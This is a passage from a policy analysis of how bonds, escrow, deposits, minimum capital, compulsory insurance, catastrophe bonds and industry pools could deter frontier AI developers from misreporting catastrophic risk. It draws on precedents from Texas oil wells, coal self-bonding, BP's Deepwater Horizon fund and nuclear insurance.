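Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This removes only the gain from the European market. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine under the same 3% ceiling, so it could choose to pay the fine and keep selling the model. The pending U.S. FRONTIER bill would go further by threatening prison for people who willfully defy an order to suspend a dangerous model.

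*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a licensing system in which developers would need a regulator's permission before building or deploying especially risky systems. The paper presents rules set in advance as an obvious supplement to lawsuits when a company could not pay for the harm. The regulator would still have to decide whether to believe the application, but the developer would have to make its case before earning anything from the system, and an inconclusive report could count against it.

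A government may hesitate to use such powers. Withdrawing a widely used model would interrupt the work of every business that depends on it, and if the regulator was wrong, the public would lose a useful system for no benefit. Politicians also worry about foreign rivals. In September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution".

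In nuclear power, governments do sometimes act, often after a disaster. Trout writes that Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. He also considers the U.S. regulator's power to revoke a reactor's license an important check on operators that ignore pressure from their peers.

A developer will discount a threat that it doesn't expect the government to carry out. With a 25% chance of detection, a ban that the regulator always enforced would reduce the example developer's expected gain of $20 billion by $5 billion. If the developer thought the regulator would enforce the ban only one time in five, the expected reduction would be $1 billion.

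## Posted bonds and escrowed capital

A penalty deters a developer less if the developer doubts that the government will enforce it, or expects to have spent its money by the time the penalty is due. A government can reduce both problems by collecting the money before the developer releases anything. Landlords do this with deposits. A tenant who breaks a window and moves out with an empty bank account still pays for it, because the landlord already has the money.

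### Types of bond

A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a company posts in advance and loses if it breaks a stated condition. For a *cash bond*, the company deposits money or other valuable assets with the regulator, which returns them once the company has met its obligations. For a *surety bond*, the company pays a yearly premium to an insurer or bank, which promises to pay the regulator up to a fixed amount if the company defaults. The economist Judson Boomhower, who studied these bonds in the oil industry, explains in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015) that after paying the regulator, the guarantor seeks repayment from the company, which a liability insurer would not normally do.

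A company that *self-bonds* posts nothing and promises to pay out of its own assets. In *escrow*, a neutral party, such as a bank, holds the money until agreed conditions are met.

| Arrangement | Who has the money beforehand | Who loses it if the developer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The developer | The developer, if it can still pay |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
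| Cash bond | The regulator | The developer |
| Surety bond | The guarantor | The developer if it can repay the guarantor, otherwise the guarantor |
| Self-bond | The developer | The developer, if it can still pay |
| Escrow | A neutral party | The developer |

A self-bond, like a fine, is paid from the developer's own assets, so it offers no more protection if the developer runs out of money.

### What posting adds to a fine

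A developer cannot spend a cash bond, pay it to shareholders or move it to another company. Because the regulator already holds the cash, the regulator generally has first claim on it, ahead of the developer's other creditors.

These advantages matter only if the regulator might otherwise fail to collect. The example developer has $500 billion, and with a 25% chance of detection, it must face an $80 billion fine to make lying unprofitable. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the money will be gone before the regulator can collect. The fine is then worth $72 billion on average, and lying leaves the developer an average of $2 billion ahead. A bond would be an expensive way to solve such a small problem. The regulator could instead raise the fine to about $89 billion, which would cost an honest developer nothing unless investigators made a mistake.

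But if the developer would have at most $60 billion left when the regulator came to collect, no fine would be large enough, because a 25% chance of losing $60 billion is an expected loss of only $15 billion. A bond posted while the developer still had its money would keep the full $80 billion at stake.

A company can also post money that nobody could collect from it after a disaster. Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, slightly more than the example developer's bond. A catastrophe could wipe out the value that let the company raise so much, but a regulator would still hold any cash it had taken beforehand.

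A company cannot post more than it owns or can borrow. If nobody will lend to the example developer, its largest possible bond is $500 billion, and the chance of detection still has to be at least 4%. A lender could put up another $500 billion, but if the bond were forfeited, the developer would have nothing left to repay the loan. The lender would probably refuse, or demand so much control that it would in effect run the company.

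A bond, like a fine, deters only lies that investigators find before a catastrophe. If they find the lie afterwards, the owners lose nothing extra, because the victims would have claimed the $80 billion refund even if the report had been honest.

### How large a bond must be

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to stop police officers from taking bribes. In their scheme an officer pays an entrance fee on joining, earns extra salary roughly equal to the interest on it, and gets the value back as a pension. An officer who is fired for corruption loses it. (This is the same Gary Becker who wrote the standard account of expected penalties.)

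The fee has to outweigh the temptation. In its simplest form, the rule is

bond = gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection,

or G/q, the same as the fine that makes a lie unprofitable, so the example developer needs an $80 billion bond. As with the fine, $60 billion is enough if the developer also loses the gain whenever it is caught.

The required bond grows with the amount a developer could gain by lying. Gan's formula put the cost of a three-month delay at $118 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A developer that could avoid that delay by lying would need to post a $472 billion bond, nearly everything the example developer has.

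One bond may also have to back several reports. Suppose the example developer files two at about the same time, could gain $20 billion by lying in each, and has an independent 25% chance of being caught each time. Lying in both earns $40 billion and carries a 44% chance of losing the bond. With an $80 billion bond, the expected loss is $35 billion, so the developer would lie in both. Deterring this would take a bond of about $91 billion.

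### What it costs to tie the money up

In Becker and Stigler's scheme, honest officers earn a return on the bonds they post, so posting them costs little. A developer could also earn interest on its bond, but probably less than its investors expect from the business. If investors expect 10% a year and the bond earns 4%, an $80 billion cash bond costs the developer $4.8 billion a year.

A surety bond might be cheaper. Boomhower reports that oil companies in Texas typically paid yearly premiums of 1% to 2.5% of a bond's face value, although risky companies could pay more than 10% to 15%. At those rates, an $80 billion bond would cost a safe company $0.8 billion to $2 billion a year and a risky one $8 billion or more. But no insurer is likely to guarantee $80 billion for one company, since the largest liability policies run to a few billion.

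The total cost depends on how quickly investigators find lies. Call the yearly chance of detection d and the yearly cost of tying up a dollar c. If the regulator holds the bond for T years, it catches a lie with a probability of roughly d × T, so the bond must be G/(d × T). Tying up that sum for T years costs

c × T × G/(d × T) = G × c/d.

The holding period cancels out. A regulator can hold a small bond for a long time or a large one for a short time, and the cost to the developer is about the same. (The formula ignores discounting and treats the yearly chances of detection as if they simply added up.)

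If capital costs 6% a year and lies have a 25% yearly chance of detection, a bond large enough to deter lying costs 24% of a $20 billion gain, or $4.8 billion. If investigators find only 5% of lies each year, the bond costs 120% of the gain, or $24 billion, and an honest developer with a safe system worth $20 billion would not release it. A bond large enough to deter lying therefore also stops safe releases unless the yearly chance of detection is higher than the yearly cost of capital.

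### Forfeiture triggers for a risk report

A bond needs a forfeiture trigger, the event or finding that causes the developer to lose it. A risk report could have three.

The most important trigger for forfeiting the bond is a proved misreport, because the bond is meant to deter lying. Misreporting is also the hardest trigger to prove, so lawmakers could limit it to false statements that an auditor can check against the developer's records.

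An unreported safety incident is easier to prove, because it often leaves logs, witnesses or an outside victim. Hiding one may also be worth less to the developer. If it avoids a one-month delay, the gain is about $2.8 billion on the lower of the earlier estimates. If investigators find half of all hidden incidents, the developer needs to lose only $5.6 billion when caught to offset that gain.

The regulator should therefore take only part of the bond for a smaller violation. If it took all $80 billion for one late incident report, a developer that had already missed the deadline would have no bond left to lose by lying about everything else. The regulator might also hesitate to impose such a harsh penalty.

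The third possible trigger is a catastrophe, whether or not the developer lied. It requires no proof about anyone's beliefs, but it deters a judgment-proof company very little, because victims could probably have claimed the money anyway. Its main use is to ensure that some cash is available to compensate them.

The government has to win its case before it can collect a fine, but it already holds a cash bond, so a developer that disputes whether a trigger has occurred has to argue for the money's return. An escrow agent could hold the money instead and release it only on the order of a court or an independent panel. That would be slower but fairer to honest developers that investigators wrongly find at fault.

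The regulator also has to decide when to return the money. A coal company can finish cleaning up a mine, and under federal law its liability lasts for 5 to 10 years after self-sustaining vegetation has taken hold, according to slides from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. An AI system has no equivalent end point. The regulator could return the bond when the developer withdraws the model, but a developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) anyone can download.

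Returning the money in stages would cost less but weaken the deterrent. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance of finding a lie in each of five years. If the regulator holds $80 billion for the whole period, a liar's expected loss is $20 billion. If it returned half after the first year, another quarter after the second and the rest after the third, the expected loss would be only $7 billion.

### Deposits for self-reported pollution

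Many places charge a small deposit on a bottle and refund it to whoever brings the bottle back. People who throw the bottle away lose the deposit without anyone having to catch them littering.

Joseph Swierzbinski applied a similar idea to pollution in a 1994 paper, *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*. He studied a regulator that relies on companies to report their own emissions, and whose inspections are expensive and penalties limited. The best scheme in his model resembles a refundable deposit, in which companies pay first and get money back if an inspection shows that they complied.

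This approach would greatly reduce the amount a developer has to post before filing a risk report. Suppose a developer can gain $20 billion by lying. Every developer pays $20 billion before it files, the regulator inspects one report in four, and a developer whose report is inspected and proves accurate receives $80 billion. An honest developer expects to get back a quarter of $80 billion, which is what it paid. A liar gets nothing back, so its lost deposit cancels its gain from lying. An ordinary bond would have to be four times as large. With a gain of $118 billion, the deposit would be $118 billion instead of $472 billion.

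The deposit can be smaller because the developer loses a reward as well as its own money. With four developers, the regulator could fund the reward by inspecting exactly one and paying it everyone's deposits. But no company would like a three-in-four chance of losing $20 billion, even if it breaks even on average.

The scheme also depends on whether inspectors can confirm that a report is honest. If they could recognize only half of all lies, some liars would collect the reward, and both the deposit and the reward would have to double. Inspectors might not be able to confirm any statement about what a company privately believes. A regulator that owes $80 billion to every honest company it inspects also has a strong reason to inspect fewer of them.

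### Assurance bonds for unknown risks

The economist Charles Perrings proposed in 1989 that companies trying out new activities with uncertain environmental effects should post a bond. In 1990, he and Robert Costanza developed the idea into a "flexible assurance bonding system". A company would deposit an amount equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage its project could cause, and the money would earn interest in escrow. The company would get it back as it showed that the worst case had not happened or would be less serious than feared. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for repairs and compensation.

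An assurance bond reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally the public bears the risk of a new activity's unknown dangers until somebody proves harm. Under a bond, the company pays for that uncertainty every year because its money is tied up, so it has a reason to fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

For the example developer, the largest possible damage is at least $10 trillion, 20 times its assets, so it could not post the full bond. A company that does the research and can shrink its bond by reporting reassuring test results also has another reason to hide alarming ones. Independent scientists would have to set the bond amount, and they would still need the developer's data. A bond based on G/q avoids part of this problem because its size does not depend on how dangerous the system is, although the regulator would have to estimate the gain.

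### Objections to bonds

In 1993, Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy published a critique, *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, which identified three main obstacles.

The first problem is liquidity. A company can be worth a great deal and still lack the cash to post a large bond. This is a serious problem for AI start-ups, which spend their cash on computing power and may be worth billions before they make a profit. A smaller developer gains less by lying and so needs a smaller bond, but it may still not have enough cash. If it could gain $100 million by lying and the chance of detection were 25%, it would need a $400 million bond. Large bonds could therefore leave the market to a few rich companies.

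The second is the law, because courts in the United States and Britain generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes one side instead of compensating the other. Lawmakers can avoid that rule by requiring the bond in a statute, but in the United States they would still face the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In 1998, the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping all of the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to declare on leaving the country, because the loss was grossly disproportionate to the offense. A developer could cite that case and argue that its false report had harmed nobody, although the Court has not settled whether the ban protects companies. A regulator could reply that $80 billion is only enough to cancel the gain from lying.

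The third obstacle is moral hazard, the incentive to behave badly when nobody can see it. A regulator that keeps forfeited bonds may be tempted to claim that an honest company broke the rules. An $80 billion bond is several times the annual budget of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. Companies that expected this would refuse to post bonds, or would demand higher profits to cover the risk. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation by sending forfeited money to the Treasury or a victims' fund and having an independent panel decide whether a company broke the rules.

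According to the critique, bonds work best when people understand the possible damage, can observe what the company does, and know when the obligation ends. Catastrophic AI risk meets none of these conditions. A narrower duty, such as publishing the results of specified tests, comes much closer to meeting them.

### Texas oil and gas wells

The best evidence on bonds comes from oil drilling. A company that has finished with a well is supposed to plug it with cement to keep it from polluting groundwater. Companies that go out of business sometimes leave their wells unplugged, and the state pays to plug these "orphan wells". In 2001 and 2002, the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, imposed about $5.2 million in penalties for rule violations but collected only about $1.7 million, mostly because the companies that owed the rest had closed and had no assets.

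In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Most had previously paid a small annual fee instead. A company could post $2 for each foot of well depth, or a flat amount of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. In later years, 97% of bonded companies used a guarantor instead of their own cash. Boomhower estimates that a low-risk company with five wells might have paid $330 a year, and a high-risk one $2,475 plus collateral.

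The law took effect for each company when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal dates and companies could not change them, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet.

The requirement caused about 5% to 7% of producers to leave the industry, on top of the roughly 10% that would have left anyway. Most were small. Among the smallest fifth of companies, the share that left rose from about 17% the year before to 28% that year, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. The companies that left had committed more environmental violations per well. Production by the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the published version of the study, finds that larger companies with better environmental records took over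 most of the lost production.

The environment also benefited. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, companies that closed left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, notes that large drillers' violations did not meaningfully change. Well blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69%.

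The evidence for the environmental improvements is weaker than the evidence for closures, because it comes mostly from comparing Texas before and after the law, and something else might have changed at the same time. Boomhower checked the state's other new rules and found nothing likely to explain the results. In a comparison with neighboring Louisiana, blowouts still fell by 51%.

A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than even the $250,000 bond. The bonds may still have affected these larger accidents, because guarantors charged dangerous companies more or refused to cover them. If so, a bond much smaller than the possible harm could also make AI development safer. But guarantors in Texas could judge thousands of companies by their past accidents and violations, while the few companies that build frontier AI models have no record of catastrophes to judge them by.

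Bonds did not permanently solve the problem of orphan wells in Texas. They covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). By May 2026 the state's bill for plugging orphan wells had reached a record $202 million, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026).

Lawmakers set bonds too low and rarely raise them. Plugging an oil or gas well on federal property and restoring the land around it costs $71,000 on average, according to a government estimate cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). At that price, a $250,000 bond would pay for three wells. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that required bonds were below the average plugging cost in 11 of the 13 states studied. Some states have started to adjust their bonds, including Utah, which now requires more from companies with many low-producing wells, according to the Environmental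 Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A fixed bond for AI developers would probably become too small even faster, because their revenue can triple in a year, and the gain from lying about risk grows with it.

Companies can also transfer their obligations to other companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to end up with lower-revenue companies, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer might similarly sell a risky model to a small company, so a regulator would need to hold the original bond until the buyer had posted its own.

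### Coal mines without collateral

Coal companies in the United States must restore the land they have mined and guarantee that they can pay for it. Federal law lets states accept a self-bond from a company that looks financially strong. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that some people in the field considered self-bonds riskier than before because of bankruptcies and falling demand for coal. In an earlier review of coal and other mining, oil and gas, and wind and solar power, GAO found that only surface coal mines could self-bond.

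To qualify for self-bonding, a company needed a history of solvency and had to pass one of several tests, such as having a high bond rating or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its domestic tangible net worth, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor.

These checks did not prevent the three largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, from filing for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had about $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by WORC, which campaigned against the practice. Insurance Journal (2016) put the total at $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

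The states had little money to draw on for cleanup. In Wyoming, Alpha promised $67 million toward $411 million of cleanup, Arch promised $75 million toward $486 million, and Peabody promised $127 million toward $790 million, or about 16 cents on the dollar in each case, according to the Columbia slides. Peabody told the bankruptcy court that it would have to stop mining if it had to secure the full amount (Wyoming Public Media, 2016). If a regulator waits until a company is in trouble to demand a bond, the demand may close the company and leave the public with the whole bill.

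Shogren and his colleagues worried that a regulator would be too eager to take a company's money, but regulators can also be too reluctant to ask for it. Three weeks before Arch declared bankruptcy, campaigners complained that Wyoming was still accepting Arch's self-bonds despite signs of severe financial distress. Federal officials then warned the state that it might be breaking the law, according to WORC's *Arch Coal Commits to Replace Risky Self-Bonds*.

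In the end, federal judges required all three companies to replace their self-bonds when they left bankruptcy, and Peabody obtained about $1.26 billion in surety bonds and joined a state bond pool in Indiana, according to its law firm, Jones Day (2017). The companies could replace the bonds because they still had profitable mines and could shed other debts. An AI developer that had caused a catastrophe might have neither advantage.

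An AI company's promise to set aside some of its own money has the same weakness as a self-bond if the company still controls the money. OpenAI's idea of "self-insurance" would have this weakness unless an outside party held the funds.

### BP's fund after Deepwater Horizon

The oil company BP set up the best-known large escrow fund after a disaster. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Eight weeks later, after talks with the White House, the company agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for people and businesses with claims against it.

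BP planned to pay the sum in installments, with $5 billion by the end of 2010 and $1.25 billion in each later quarter. It pledged some of its American assets as security in the meantime and suspended its dividend for the rest of the year. Federal law would have capped its liability for damages at $75 million, on top of the cleanup costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP said it would not rely on that limit.

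The fund protected victims in case BP ran out of money or delayed payment for years. It could have made BP more careful before the explosion only to the extent that BP expected such a deal. BP also had enough income to pay for the spill and survive, although the spill eventually cost it about $65 billion, more than three times the size of the fund.

Under a similar agreement after a $10 trillion catastrophe, a government could collect only what the developer had left. Governments have much more influence over a company that wants to keep operating, as BP did, than over one that is already worthless. To deter a false report, the regulator would have to collect the money before the release.

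### Proposals for AI developers

Hardly anyone has proposed that AI developers post a bond against false risk reports. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires one, and the published ideas that come closest serve other purposes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, but outside investors lose their money on those bonds when a disaster happens. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Its list of key provisions includes no bond or escrow, although the document opens by warning that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer could absorb.

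Trout's question about $80 billion in cash reserves was a thought experiment about a rule like the minimum-asset requirements that Shavell (2005) analyzed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Under such a rule, a company only has to own enough money and can keep control of it.

The size of the necessary bond may explain the lack of proposals. A requirement to post $80 billion would be hard to pass, and only a few developers could meet it. A smaller bond for duties that an auditor can check would be more realistic. Tying up the $5.6 billion needed to deter the example developer from hiding an incident would cost it about $340 million a year, compared with $4.8 billion a year for the full bond. The smaller bond would make it more expensive to hide the evidence that outsiders need to draw their own conclusions, though it would not make the developer's conclusions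 honest.

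## Minimum capital, compulsory insurance and industry pools

A bond takes a developer's money before anything goes wrong. Governments more often let a company keep its money but require it to show that enough is available to cover a liability. A minimum-capital rule requires the company to hold a certain amount of capital, compulsory insurance requires it to buy coverage from an insurer, and an industry pool requires its competitors to contribute. All three make more money available to victims, but they do not always give the developer more to lose, so it matters whose behavior the extra money would change.

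### Minimum capital

Shavell analyzed minimum-asset rules in 2005, using a model of people who differ in how much they own and how much they gain from a dangerous activity. The government can see what people own but not how careful they are. In this model, the only effect of a minimum-asset rule is to keep people below the minimum out of the activity, so those above it behave as they did before.

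A minimum capital requirement helps by keeping out the people with the fewest assets, who would take the least care and have the least reason to consider the harm. But it also keeps out some people whose activity is worthwhile. For example, a hypothetical start-up might have $5 billion in recoverable assets and a system that would earn it $200 million but has a 0.5% chance of causing a $20 billion accident. The expected loss is $100 million, which is one-fiftieth of the start-up's assets and half of what the system would earn, so releasing it does more good than harm on average. A rule that required the start-up to own $20 billion would still stop the release.

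Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone who owns almost enough to pay for the harm has almost the right incentives, so letting them take part does very little damage if they should have stayed out and real good if they should participate.

Unlike the people in the model, companies can raise capital. Suppose the law required the example developer to have $1 trillion that victims could collect, and its investors supplied the missing $500 billion. The developer would then spend $2.3 billion on care instead of $1.6 billion, and lying about its risk would stop being profitable once that risk reached 2% instead of 4%. The rule would change the developer's behavior because its owners would have more of their own money at stake. The 2% threshold is still ten times the regulator's limit, though, and a $10 trillion minimum would close the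 industry.

### Compulsory insurance

Shavell illustrates compulsory insurance with a person who has $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person pays in advance for harm that exceeds their assets.

The effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe the person's precautions. If it can, and adjusts the premium to match, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $500 in premium. Without insurance, it would save only $100 in expected losses. Shavell proves that policyholders whose premiums adjust this way take as much care as if they owned the whole required sum, and that the best insurance requirement then does more good than the best minimum-asset rule.

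If the insurer cannot observe precautions, insurance makes people less careful. Suppose the start-up fully insures against its $20 billion accident, at a premium that doesn't depend on how careful it is. The insurer would then pay for everything, so the start-up would no longer have its own $5 billion at stake and would have no financial reason to take care. Most of the laws Shavell examined reduce this problem by letting a company count its own assets toward the required sum. With that allowance, the start-up would need only about $15 billion of cover, and its own $5 billion would remain at risk.

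Insurance can weaken incentives even when an accident would still bankrupt the policyholder, because an accident can't take money already spent on premiums. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $50 can spend $2.49 to cut the chance of a $100 accident from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the person $2.50 in expected losses, so it is just worth buying. After paying about $3.66 for compulsory cover, the person has only $46.34 left to lose, so the same precaution saves $2.32 and is no longer worth buying. This effect is negligible for the example developer, because a fair premium for $20 billion of cover at a 0.2% risk is $40 million, out of its $500 billion.

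A risk-neutral company that cannot fully pay for the harm it might cause won't buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. Shavell shows that even when insurance is mandatory, such a company buys only the minimum the law requires.

A risk-averse company might buy some insurance voluntarily, and Shavell notes that forbidding this could make it more careful. The law already stops people from insuring against criminal fines and some civil penalties. It should probably also bar insurance against fines for false risk reports, because an insurer that paid the fine would remove the fine's incentive to report honestly.

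The example developer could in theory afford full cover, but nobody could honestly sell it the policy. With efficient care, its risk is 0.01%, so a fair premium for $10 trillion of cover would be $1 billion, a small part of its $20 billion gain. However, all U.S. property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so an insurer that promised $10 trillion would be judgment-proof too.

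### The effect of $20 billion of cover

The table shows how $20 billion of cover, about the most that commercial insurers could provide, would affect the start-up and the example developer if each could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The last column assumes that the insurer knows the true risk and charges for it.

| Developer (both invented) | Gain from deployment | Recoverable assets | Assets plus cover | Risk at which lying stops paying, uninsured | The same, insured |
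|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $200 million | $5 billion | $25 billion | 4% | 0.8% |
| Example developer | $20 billion | $500 billion | $520 billion | 4% | 3.85% |

Insurance multiplies the money available to pay claims by five for the start-up and by 1.04 for the example developer. This could change the start-up's behavior a good deal, while the example developer would spend about $39 million more on care, on top of $1.6 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts the same pattern in the real industry, with insurers reducing the problem reliably for smaller developers and only slightly for the largest.

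The last column also depends on the insurer learning the true risk. If the insurer relied only on the developer's report, the premium would not rise with the true risk, and both thresholds would return to about 4%.

### A narrow mandate

Even so, Trout favors compulsory insurance for the largest developers. He thinks insurers can influence them in other ways, by inspecting their work, making cover conditional on particular safeguards and paying for safety research.

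He warns against a broad insurance mandate with low limits, such as $100 million per developer. Insurers would compete for business and learn the size of the risks only from claims. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them, as they already do with many AI risks. (State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).) The richest companies would use a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so the risk would stay within the same corporate group.

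Trout would instead require only a few frontier developers to buy cover, and only for specific catastrophic risks. Each policy would provide at least about $2 billion in cover and could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a pure captive would not count.

Insurers told him that they might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Governments could encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to set up a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers if they did not. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, and developers could lend it their engineers. Either body would probably be the only seller,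 which would give it more reason to pay for safety research because no competing insurer could use the results for free.

Even if the premium were 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of revenue for a company with $70 billion in annual sales. That would hardly affect a decision worth $20 billion. The insurer's power would come mainly from refusing cover, since a developer could not legally operate without a policy, and the insurer would in effect issue private licenses. A mutual might hesitate to refuse cover to one of its owners, or be too quick to refuse it to a competitor of the others.

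This kind of oversight also needs strong liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) on a draft California policy report warns that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their risks unless the companies are liable for the resulting harms. An insurer has little reason to investigate harms it would never have to pay for, so a liability shield like the one proposed in Illinois would undermine an insurance mandate. Trout adds that a monopoly insurer may prefer low safety standards under a negligence rule, because courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry and higher standards would make more policyholders liable. He therefore prefers strict liability.

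### Doubts from cyber insurance

Drawing on the record of insurers that cover hacking and data breaches, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that liability and insurance are the best way to make AI safer. Their main concern is that insurers will struggle to assess the risk of a particular AI developer. They expect insurers to set premiums using facts that are easy to verify, such as a company's size and the industries it sells to.

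Cyber insurers' financial results are better than this might suggest. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums that year. Trout takes this as evidence that they price the risk well overall. He accepts that it is little evidence that they can distinguish riskier customers from safer ones, and that they limit or exclude cover for the worst losses. An insurer can therefore make money without knowing which of its customers are dangerous. If a developer's premium depends on its revenue, the developer saves nothing by hiding a risk from the insurer, but the insurer also has no reason to look for one.

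Trout replies that insurers can demand precautions without pricing them exactly. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in. He also points to nuclear power, where a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious reactor accident in about 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

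The nuclear result is encouraging because it shows that people with money at stake can estimate the risk of a rare disaster more accurately than officials. But nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power plants, which change slowly. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and an insurer that had just finished studying the old one would have to start again.

### Catastrophe bonds

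AI Frontiers proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer would set up a separate legal entity that sells bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer would pay the investors a *coupon*, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster occurred, the entity would release some or all of the collateral for payouts, and the investors would lose that money.

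The contract must define precisely what triggers payment. A court award of damages is an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The trigger could also be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids disputes over responsibility but means that one developer's carelessness costs the others as much as it costs that developer. One compromise is to move the money into escrow after a measurable event and pay it out after a court confirms liability.

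Under the proposal's assumptions, investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. With government mandates and more confident investors, the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The developer does not lose the collateral, so a disaster costs it no more than before. Its incentive comes from the coupon, which would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Suppose one developer's share of the collateral is $100 million. If a better safety score cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $4 million a year, or $40 million a year if its share were $1 billion. These savings might pay for some extra testing, but no developer would give up a $20 billion release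 for them.

The information these bonds produce could be more valuable than the money they provide. To sell them, developers would have to publish safety data and submit to outside audits. The price would also give the public a risk estimate that did not come from the developer, though a very rough one, because investors in unfamiliar risks demand much more than their expected loss. Using AI Frontiers' formula and the range of mark-ups it discusses, a 12% coupon is consistent with an expected yearly loss of anywhere from 1.7% to 4%.

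### Nuclear power's industry pool

Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators already share the cost of each other's accidents. Congress passed the act in 1957, after utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Morgan Lewis's *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports that the act now runs until the end of 2065.

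The operator of each nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every covered reactor in the country pay a *retrospective premium*, which falls due only after the accident. The maximum premium is $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Adding the first $500 million brings the total to $15.5 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would raise it to about $16.3 billion. This is consistent with the figure of more than $16 billion in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance*.

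That total is also the most the industry has to pay. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* explains that if the damage is greater, Congress must review the accident and take whatever action is needed to compensate the public fully and promptly. The law does not specify where that money would come from.

An operator owes the same retrospective premium for an accident at its own reactor as for one across the country, so the pool gives it almost no extra reason to be careful. The pool does give operators a reason to watch each other, and they do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety advice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes a case in which the institute took warnings that managers had ignored to a utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer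 lost their jobs. He attributes the industry's self-regulation partly to shared insurance, but also to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action.

The institute normally keeps its safety ratings private. This may make operators more candid with each other, but the public learns less from the system than the regulator and the insurers do.

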